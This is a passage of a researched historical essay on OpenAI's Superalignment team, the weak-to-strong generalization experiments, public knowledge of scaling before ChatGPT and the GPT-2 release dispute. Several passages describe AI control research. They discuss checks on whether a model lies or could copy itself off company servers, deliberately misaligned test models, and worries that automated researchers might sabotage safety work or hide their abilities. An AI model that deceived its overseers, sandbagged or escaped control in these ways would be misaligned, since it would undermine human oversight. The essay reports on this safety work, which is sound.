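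Most of what OpenAI proposed in 2023 would also constrain the company only later. Altman wrote that independent review before training might be important "at some point". Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an oil company that calls climate change its main concern and promises to do whatever environmentalists want once the threat becomes real. In May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever asked for inspections of future systems above a certain level of capability or compute, but wrote that the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. On that view, the proposed rules would not yet have applied to ChatGPT.

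## What did the Superalignment effort make public, and what became of it?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured so far. The team lasted ten months. Its central idea, that AI systems should do most of the research, had been public since before ChatGPT. The deadline, the compute and Sutskever's involvement were new, and so was the statement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

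### The plan

Leike had warned in OpenAI's 2022 plan that training with human feedback would probably not be enough. In the announcement published by OpenAI, he and Sutskever went further and wrote that it would not scale to superintelligence. They wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. To make sure that they could trust the first such researcher, they planned to:

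1. train it with the help of other AI systems that assist people in judging difficult work, and study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't
2. search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network
3. train some misaligned models on purpose, to see whether these checks would catch them

The Superalignment team set itself a demanding standard of success: convincing other specialists in machine learning and safety that it had solved the problem.

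Leike gave more detail three weeks later to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted to hand over one kind of task after another, rather than replace his colleagues one at a time, until machines did 99 or 99.9 per cent of the work. If people do only a hundredth of the work on each project, the same number of people can finish up to a hundred times as many projects. Leike thought the wider field would automate running experiments anyway, and that his team would have to automate the harder job of deciding which ones were worth running, on a subject where experts disagreed about almost everything.

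Filan returned to a problem that Leike and his colleagues had admitted in 2022. A machine creative enough to do this job, and able to make plans and understand how AI systems go wrong, may already be dangerous. If the team could make such a machine safe, it is unclear what would be left for the machine to solve.

Leike replied that nobody knew the order in which these abilities would appear. Developers could measure how well a model lied, or whether it could copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helped. They could also give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, so that it would not need long-term goals. This would probably make it less capable, but the team could accept that because an automated researcher doesn't have to compete with other products. Filan pointed out that choosing the next experiment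 well requires some idea of the overall goal. Leike agreed, and said that people could put the goal in the prompt without training the model to pursue it for years. His reply is reasonable, but the plan still depends on useful abilities arriving before dangerous ones.

The same automated researchers could also speed up work on making AI more capable. Leike answered that far fewer people worked on alignment, so equal help would make a bigger difference to alignment. His argument assumes the help would be equal, but automated researchers run on GPUs, and the company that owns the GPUs decides how much of each kind of research they do.

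Outsiders were divided. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi welcomed a "real and meaningful commitment" but was deeply sceptical of the plan, because he couldn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. Abeba Birhane, who worked on AI accountability at Mozilla, complained of "so many grandiose sounding yet vacuous words in one blog post".

### What was already public

Leike had worked on human feedback at DeepMind for four years before he joined OpenAI in early 2021. In his essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which people on LessWrong were linking to by 11 June 2022, he argued that researchers could build a system good enough to help them find better alignment methods, then use those methods on the next system, without having to solve alignment once and for all. He acknowledged that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment.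 OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy that August. His blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, lists an essay on what a full solution might look like, dated 27 September 2022, and another giving his reasons for optimism, dated 5 December, five days after ChatGPT came out.

AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined the new one. The continuity of people and method is good evidence that Leike already believed a strong form of the ability claim in mid-2022, since he is unlikely to have planned around machines that do expert research if he thought they were unrealistic. But he could have made the same plan whether he expected them in five years or twenty-five.

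### When did Sutskever turn to safety?

In a February 2018 lecture at MIT, Sutskever described the problem of getting very intelligent systems to pursue human goals, but until 2023 he mainly worked on making models more capable. MIT Technology Review's *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI’s chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, based on an interview later that year, describes his move to Superalignment as the biggest shift of his career.

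He explained it with AlphaGo's Move 37: "Imagine that level of insight, but across everything." He thought too few leading machine learning researchers were working on how to keep such a system under control. He said he was working on the problem out of self-interest, because it was obviously important that nobody's superintelligence "go rogue". His ideal was a machine that felt about people the way parents feel about their children.

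He didn't say when he had reached these conclusions. The idea of a neural network that could do everything had always motivated him, he said, but he added, "I didn't always believe that they could." He also admitted that when OpenAI began he wasn't sure how progress would continue. His February 2016 email to Elon Musk supports this account.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's court testimony that he had thought about removing Sam Altman as chief executive for at least a year before he voted to do so in November 2023. He was therefore considering it by about the time of ChatGPT's release. He complained that Altman lied and set executives against one another, which he considered no way to reach any grand goal, including safe AGI. His testimony concerns distrust of a colleague, so it doesn't establish when he began to fear superintelligence.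 It does show how little OpenAI's public statements revealed about what their signatories thought. In May 2023, when he and Altman jointly called for international control of superintelligence, he had been thinking of removing Altman for at least six months.

The July announcement has a similar limit as evidence, because it shows only what Sutskever was willing to sign in 2023, after GPT-4, and he may have become convinced only shortly before. The four-year deadline was not a forecast. Leike and Sutskever aimed at superintelligence, the harder target, because they were so unsure how fast progress would be. Someone who gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 would have had good reason to start the same project. Sutskever's change of job is better evidence that he took the danger seriously, because he gave up leading the work that had made him famous.

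### Can a weak model train a strong one?

In December 2023, the team published its best-known result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. They gave the example of a future machine that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people must judge to be safe or unsafe. No superhuman system existed to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

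The procedure had three stages:

1. They trained a small model on questions with correct answers, then had it answer a new set of questions. Some of its answers were wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this the ceiling.

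They scored the student by the performance gap recovered, which is the student's improvement on its supervisor divided by the largest improvement possible:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly, the student trained on its answers gets 72 per cent, and the ceiling is 80 per cent. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so it has recovered 60 per cent of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60 per cent and recover none of the gap.

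The large model may not copy the small model's mistakes, even though the training rewards it for giving the same answers, because it has already learned a great deal from its original training text. If the small model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with some mistakes, it may be easier for the large one to apply a distinction it has already learned than to learn exactly where the small one goes wrong. The experiment therefore relied on the ability claim, since Burns and colleagues were trying to draw out abilities the large model had, not teach it anything new.

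The Superalignment team used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The smallest were about as capable as GPT-2. The team tested the models on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and on predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, using OpenAI's own data. The last task is called reward modelling because developers use the predicted preferences as the reward when they train a chatbot.

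| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | Best remedy | Effect of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even against the supervisor's | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Train a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one | Clear improvement, most of all for large students |
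| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First train the student on the conversations without people's preferences | Roughly 10 to 20 points more |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, which Burns and colleagues considered far from obvious in advance. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. But when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, too much training hurt the student's performance. In reward modelling, students often grew more accurate at first, then less accurate as they learned the supervisor's errors, all within the first pass through the data.

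No remedy worked well on every task. The chain of models that helped with chess made little difference to the language questions and none to reward modelling. The poor results on reward modelling matter most, because that task is closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback in its existing form would probably work badly for superhuman models, and that their own methods were demonstrations rather than practical solutions.

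The researchers also gave two reasons why the real problem might be harder than the version they tested. A future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may copy its human judges' mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Also, their strong models had probably read good human answers to many of the test questions, but no one could have written down knowledge that only a superhuman system has. To start addressing the second problem, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a newer network that had learned from images without labels. The newer network still did much better than AlexNet. None of these tests measured whether a weak supervisor can catch a strong model that is trying to deceive it.

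Later theoretical work supports part of the result and explains some of the failures. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student model can outperform its weaker teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the student's performance depends heavily on the teacher, which must be fairly accurate and have confidence that roughly matches how often it is right. Human supervisors may not meet those conditions on problems far beyond their understanding.

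"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", whose twelve authors included Sutskever and Leike, said that AI had recently advanced "faster than almost anyone anticipated" and that a growing number of researchers found superhuman models plausible within the decade.

### The missing compute

The promise of so much computing power impressed people who might have dismissed a statement of principle. An Astral Codex Ten post, quoted in the compilation *Jan Leike*, called the promise strong evidence that OpenAI really cared about alignment, because it was "more resources than would be worth spending on a posture".

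Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never delivered the computing power it had promised the team. They said that the team's regular budget never came close to 20 per cent, and that senior managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra GPUs. The promise had been vague from the start. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and one source said nobody told the team how to count it. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. Because the amount was fixed, it would be only 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power if the total grew tenfold.

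Kahn's sources were anonymous, mostly because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. They may have been biased, since people who lose a budget dispute tend to think the budget was too small. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed only about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

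So the promise is much weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than it seemed in July 2023. The shortfall is better evidence of how much compute the company's leaders wanted to give to safety than of whether they believed superintelligence was near. A company that expects AGI soon and worries about its rivals has a strong reason to use every GPU to get there first.

### Departures

In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, and told him of the decision himself. Most of the staff objected, Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in it, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said that he took no further part in directing the team, and that the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute.

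On 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving. In his statement, reproduced by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. Leike resigned the same week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

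Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing more than theories about controlling much stronger ones. That view is defensible, since researchers can learn a lot from existing systems, but it is very different from the one OpenAI had published ten months before.

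Geoffrey Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever wanted significant resources spent on safety and people like Altman, who were interested in profits, didn't. Sutskever's own account is more complicated. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he left because he "had a big new vision", and he also described a breakdown of trust, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. At the trial in May 2026, he called superalignment the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). He still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares then, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the company's faults.

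Sutskever's warm farewell in 2024 can't have been his full opinion of Altman, because he had written the board a 52-page document about Altman's alleged dishonesty. Within weeks of leaving, he had started Safe Superintelligence, a company named for both the aim he had pursued at OpenAI and the danger he had warned about there.

### Automated alignment research after the team

Leike went to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team. He took with him the idea of automating alignment research, which has since spread further. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic wrote that models able to do much of AI research were plausibly a couple of years away. They wanted to find out soon whether such models might sabotage safety work or hide their abilities, because the first of them would also carry out the first important alignment projects without close supervision. Filan had raised much the same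 worry with Leike in 2023. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that builds on Leike's 2022 proposal, concludes that there is "a real shot" at doing it safely, but that failure is also plausible.

Leike now stresses that companies improve their models in small steps. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that researchers can therefore improve their safeguards along with each new model. He is more hopeful than Sutskever, who warned in *iHuman* that people would get only one attempt. By October 2026, AI systems were doing part of the leading laboratories' research under human supervision, but nobody had produced a solution that would meet the standard Leike and Sutskever had set, with a deadline of July 2027.

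## How much could an outsider have known before ChatGPT?

By mid-2022 an outsider could read nearly all the technical evidence that had persuaded the insiders, and could pay to experiment with GPT-3. The companies withheld their newest models and their leaders' private forecasts. Gwern Branwen, who had no access to any of the three companies, reached OpenAI's conclusion from its published papers in 2020. Most specialists could read the same papers but did not reach that conclusion.

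### What was open and what was closed

The papers on scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla were free to download. At first, GPT-3 was harder to get access to, because OpenAI admitted developers from a waiting list. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), by March 2021 tens of thousands of developers were building on the company's platform, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and the service was producing 4.5 billion words a day. At that rate, it produced more text in four days than Kaplan and colleagues had used to train their models.

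On 18 November OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for GPT-3, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) called GPT-3 the "world's best-known reading and writing AI model". A year before ChatGPT, a curious and patient person could give GPT-3 three-digit sums and compare its answers with the published scores, or try a task that nobody had tested.

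| Evidence | Could outsiders see it in mid-2022? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's chart of growing compute | Yes, since May 2018 |
| Papers on scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla | Yes |
| GPT-3 itself | Yes, through a paid service |
| Ilya Sutskever's lectures and interviews | Yes, but scattered over several years and outlets |
| Gopher, Chinchilla and Gato | They could read the papers but not use the models |
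| OpenAI's staff vote on when AGI would arrive | Only the result that a journalist reported in 2020 |
| Sutskever's 2017 forecasts to Elon Musk | No; OpenAI published them in 2024 |
| Dario Amodei's memo on the "Big Blob of Compute" | No |
| Anthropic's first version of Claude | No; Anthropic did not release it that year |
| GPT-4 | No; OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023 |

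GPT-4 was the most impressive evidence that outsiders could not see, but OpenAI's staff had it for only the last three or four months before ChatGPT. That was too late to explain beliefs that insiders had formed between 2017 and 2021.

### What Gwern Branwen worked out from the papers

Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* because he thought GPT-3 had "sunk almost without a trace". He had not expected GPT-3 to do so well. Earlier large models had made him think that the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that going beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its loss still followed the trend.

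He then asked whether anybody could afford to keep scaling. GPT-3 had used only about twice as much compute as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, and he estimated that training it cost around $5 million. A model with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a large company or a government.

Branwen's main argument was that the last small improvements in a model's predictions need the most intelligence. He measured loss in bits per character, where blind guessing scores 8 and lower is better. A model that has learned how common each letter is gets down to about 5. Learning to spell takes it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 its sentences begin to make sense. People score about 0.7, which Branwen thought was more than 0.4 bits better than the models. That is a large gap, because the choice between "he" and "she" comes up so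 rarely that always getting it right saves less than 0.02 bits. Most of the remaining errors would be rare ones like this, such as writing that ice cream melts in a freezer or forgetting that a character has died. Sutskever made much the same argument with his detective story in 2021.

Branwen admitted that this argument alone had never convinced him. Learning anything deep might have required more text than exists, or a network far too large to build. GPT-3's results changed his mind, as GPT-2's had changed Amodei's.

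He also tried to work out who else believed in the scaling hypothesis. About three months after the GPT-3 paper, he wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind did not believe in it "the way that Sutskever, Amodei and others" at OpenAI did. He pointed to the disdain for scaling among researchers on Twitter and to rivals' failure to build a comparable model. On 26 October 2020, 152 days after the paper came out, he could find none with more than the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which was older than GPT-3. He thought rivals had the money and the chips but lacked "the courage of their convictions", and he doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race.

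Companies can train models long before announcing them, so the absence of published models was weak evidence. But Branwen's description of DeepMind as a laboratory that expected to rebuild the brain piece by piece fits what Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have since said about their views. Branwen, an outsider, had correctly identified in 2020 which laboratory was betting on scaling and who there believed in it.

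Branwen's success doesn't show that the inference was easy. People remember Branwen's essay because it turned out well, but other outsiders looked at public data on compute and concluded that the growth in compute could not last.

In May 2022 he looked back in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. By then several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one publicly, and researchers who had dismissed the result now called it obvious. But he described scaling as "still a minority paradigm" to which many researchers were hostile.

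Branwen also suggested that people outside the field had noticed so little partly because the gap between the best AI and the AI most people used was wider than it had been for a long time. People judged the technology by Alexa or bad automatic captions, while Google had PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that hardly anyone outside the company could try. Another reason he gave was the pandemic, which had taken up everyone's attention. He expected the gap to persist because large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use such models directly. He later marked this prediction as the most important one he got wrong.

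### What the newspapers and magazines printed

By the end of 2021, an outsider could have read about insiders' views in the general press without finding Branwen's website. The New Yorker had printed Sutskever's argument about prediction and understanding, Hao had written in MIT Technology Review about OpenAI's staff vote on AGI, and Fortune had reported that some OpenAI researchers expected language models to lead to AGI.

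The New York Times Magazine gave the subject its widest audience in April 2022 with Steven Johnson's article "A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?" A month later, public radio station KERA's *Hey, Siri, what happens when AI talks like humans?* (2022) introduced an interview with Johnson by telling listeners that computers had learned language so well that it was hard to tell you weren't talking to a human.

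Large publications had carried the ability claim, and even the expectation of AGI, before ChatGPT, but readers had good reason not to act on them. Hao described a field that was still debating whether human-like systems were possible, so a careful reader would have wanted to know what experts outside OpenAI thought.

### What other specialists believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. In May and June 2022, respondents read 32 statements and chose whether to agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each. There was no neutral answer, but they could decline to take a side. They also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement, in one of five ranges from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent. The published results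 cover 327 people, about 5 per cent of those who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues within three years.

One statement in the survey was that scaled-up versions of established techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Only 17 per cent agreed. Respondents had guessed, on average, that 47 per cent would, the largest error in the survey. They guessed by choosing a range, which Michael and colleagues counted as its midpoint. If everybody had chosen the correct range, the average guess would have been 10 per cent, so the averaging did not cause the error.

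A journalist who called five of these respondents at random would have had about a 40% chance of finding nobody who agreed. The respondents thought scaling was much more popular than it was. Branwen had described a similar mismatch that May, writing that most researchers had no interest in scaling but many believed its supporters had taken over the field.

But the 17 per cent figure exaggerates the distance between these researchers and the insiders, because the statement is so strong. Sutskever might have rejected it too, since he said later that year that just making GPT-3 larger would leave gaps. Fifty-seven per cent agreed with a milder statement, that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. And 36 per cent thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

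Many respondents therefore accepted that large models mattered, but thought something else would be needed. Half expected that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning drawn from linguistic theory, which GPT-3 did not have.

The sample was not typical of the field. Americans made up 58 per cent of it, against 35 per cent of the membership of the main professional association, and 37 per cent of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Among Americans, 61 per cent said that a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31 per cent of Europeans. A more representative sample might well have been more sceptical about language models.

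### What forecasters expected

Test scores are easier to check than opinions about "any important problem". In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. He reviewed the contest a year later in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022). Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. They gave a probability for every possible score rather than a single number, and each test had $5,000 in prizes.

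| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

Forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH. The best score when the contest began was 6.9 per cent, and they did not expect a system to pass 50 per cent until 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created the test, had been surprised that they expected it so soon. They overestimated progress on the altered images, so they were not pessimistic about everything.

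The Hypermind forecasters were unlucky with the date, because Google published the 50.3 per cent result on the last day that counted. Hypermind's software also limited how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI. Samotsvety worked without that limit, and it put three quarters of its probability for 2026 on scores lower than the one Google reached in 2022.

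Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, though he had no recorded predictions to prove it. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what any model could do.

Some of the improvement on MATH came from techniques that forecasters could not have read about in August 2021, because researchers published them only in 2022. These included having a model write out its working and then taking the most common of many answers. But forecasters did have a public precedent for sudden progress. As a reader of Steinhardt's review pointed out, the best score on the word-prediction test LAMBADA had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the test's introduction. That was a reason to allow for a much wider range of scores on MATH.

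Steinhardt then made his own predictions for June 2023, which he reviews in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). This time the results fell well inside his range, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had improved by taking public results more seriously, which suggests that most of the earlier error came from poor judgement. The contest can't show that insiders would have forecast better, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have recorded a prediction for MATH in 2021.

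### Hidden evidence or different conclusions?

Belief in scaling didn't closely follow access to secret results, as it should have if those results had been the main cause of the gap. Branwen had no access and was convinced. Murray Shanahan, who worked at DeepMind and saw Gato, wrote only that scaling was "maybe" enough.

The timing also suggests that secrecy was not the main reason the public heard so late. GPT-1, the scaling laws and GPT-4 each became public within about a year of the first private results, but the earliest believers were convinced about five years before the general public. By this rough estimate, unpublished results explain perhaps a fifth of the delay, and most of the rest arose because people drew different conclusions from the same evidence or never looked at it.

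Insiders probably held a larger share of the evidence privately for the claim that scaling improves a model's abilities than for the claim that it lowers a model's loss, because they could experiment with each new model before anyone else.

On the AGI claim, outsiders lacked insiders' opinions more than they lacked measurements. Sutskever's July 2017 email to Musk would have shown them how seriously OpenAI's research director took the possibility of AGI, but it contained little evidence beyond the growth in computing power, which OpenAI soon described publicly.

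## How were the laboratories' early claims received, and did ridicule quieten them?

Many researchers scoffed at talk of AGI when DeepMind and OpenAI began, and many derided the way OpenAI handled GPT-2 in 2019. The mockery does not seem to have silenced the insiders. OpenAI announced its most expensive plans for AGI within weeks of the GPT-2 dispute, although it probably became more careful about how it presented its work to other researchers.

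### Eye-rolling before GPT-2

Shane Legg told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person "on the lunatic fringe". He said DeepMind's founders still met an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences when the company started in 2010. Sam Altman told Lex Fridman in 2023 that people had thought OpenAI's founders insane for saying in 2015 that they would work on AGI. He remembered that an eminent scientist, whom he did not name, at a large company's AI laboratory had privately told reporters that the founders weren't very good and that it was ridiculous to talk about AGI.

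Both men said this after their companies had succeeded, when a story of early mockery made them look brave. A remark from the time partly supports their account. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, chief scientist at Baidu, where Dario Amodei then worked, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng allowed that dangerous machines might exist in the far future, so he was mocking the urgency more than the idea. Other doubters argued seriously, as Carl Shulman did in his answer to Legg's 2009 forecast.

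### Nine months of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version less than a tenth of that size. It also withheld the training data and training code. Seven OpenAI employees, including Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing.

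OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. In its February announcement, it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time.

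| Date | Largest version released | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million parameters | It feared misuse of the full model |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August 2019 | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

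OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

In the meantime OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers, who studied how people might misuse them. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2, with the better samples picked out by a person, as a propagandist would do. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72 per cent of one group found these articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. In later Cornell tests, readers scored the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of ten for credibility, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two helps to explain why OpenAI released the full model.

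The other findings were less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but considered this too inaccurate to use alone. If 100 of 10,000 messages came from a machine, and the detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the human messages, it would flag 95 machine messages and 495 human ones.

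OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that the company had found people discussing GPT-2's usefulness for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases of misuse. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat. The absence of known misuse is also weak evidence about the full model, because the public could not download it until the day the report was published.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

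The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that OpenAI could have handled the release of GPT-2 much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. It thought that hinting at dangers without backing them up was itself risky. Hugh Zhang disputed the danger itself in an open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. Photo editing would have been the ultimate propaganda tool a hundred years ago, he argued, when most people thought photographs could not lie, but now that people know about it, they mostly use it for pranks. Zhang expected readers to become sceptical of text in the same way.

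Zhang also objected that OpenAI had based its case on a handful of samples. OpenAI had admitted in a footnote that it chose the samples by hand, though it thought them fairly representative. It also said GPT-2 needed a few tries to produce good text, succeeded about half the time on familiar subjects, and sometimes described fires burning under water. Sebastian Ruder, a language researcher, wrote in his newsletter *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* that the samples looked extremely coherent "if you're not concentrating".

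*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang in The Gradient, defended the company by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Scepticism also does harm that the comparison with Photoshop leaves out, because readers who distrust everything will reject true reports too.

In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, reviewed the forecasts he had helped to write. He concluded that all the misuses OpenAI had listed did happen, but years later, with much better models, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He said he and his colleagues had erred because OpenAI had done too few experiments to support each warning, and because they had imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do. Few organisations have OpenAI's skills, so abuse became common only when products such as ChatGPT made the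 technology easy to use. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use, which was mass-producing poor text to make money online.

Zhang and EFF were therefore largely right about GPT-2, but not about every later model. In 2025 OpenAI itself wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, said none of the caution depended on that expectation (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time.

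The February 2019 announcement supports Brundage. It doesn't mention AGI or a sudden jump, and it lists ordinary harms such as spam. OpenAI did say its concerns might grow, so it was partly practising for later models, but a developer who expects steady improvement also has reason to practise. Brundage feared OpenAI was now setting a standard under which nobody could act on a danger without overwhelming evidence that it was imminent. He had a point, because a precaution can be sensible even if the harm never happens.

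### Was it a publicity stunt?

Anima Anandkumar, director of machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the idea that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release" as clickbait. Clark replied on Twitter that OpenAI was worried about impersonation and fake news. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described the exchange in a blog post that Zeus News reproduces. He thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff often spoke about misuse and could have been sincerely worried when they saw the fake articles. But the big news stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's announcement, and Lipton thought the company habitually used its blog to win attention for immature work. He recalled that it had once got into the New York Times by showing that a program trained towards the wrong goal behaves badly, a result he found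 unsurprising.

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, under embargo, and had given some outlets access to a demonstration. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* called the advance email "par for the course", and suggested that an honest headline would have been that OpenAI had improved a text generator. The Guardian told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse, and Wired ran the headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". OpenAI's announcement was milder than either and did not contain the phrase "too dangerous", though its decision to withhold the model encouraged journalists to use it.

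These facts show that OpenAI wanted coverage, but not whether it withheld the model to get it. A company that sincerely wanted a public debate about fake text would have wanted coverage too.

The coverage also taught some people something new. A reader who ran a research centre on communication and health at Northwestern University wrote to Lipton that he had followed machine learning since the 1980s and published on it, but hadn't known that programs could now write long passages of connected text. He thought specialists had lost sight of how remarkable this was. Lipton agreed that the public should hear about the state of the art, but not through a splashy press release mixed with a poorly explained policy argument.

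### Did withholding the model harm research?

Anandkumar also objected on behalf of researchers. In VentureBeat's *AI Weekly experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat*, she said that secrecy hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and would do little to stop malicious people, who could reproduce the model from OpenAI's paper and blog post. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, recreated it. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding a model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

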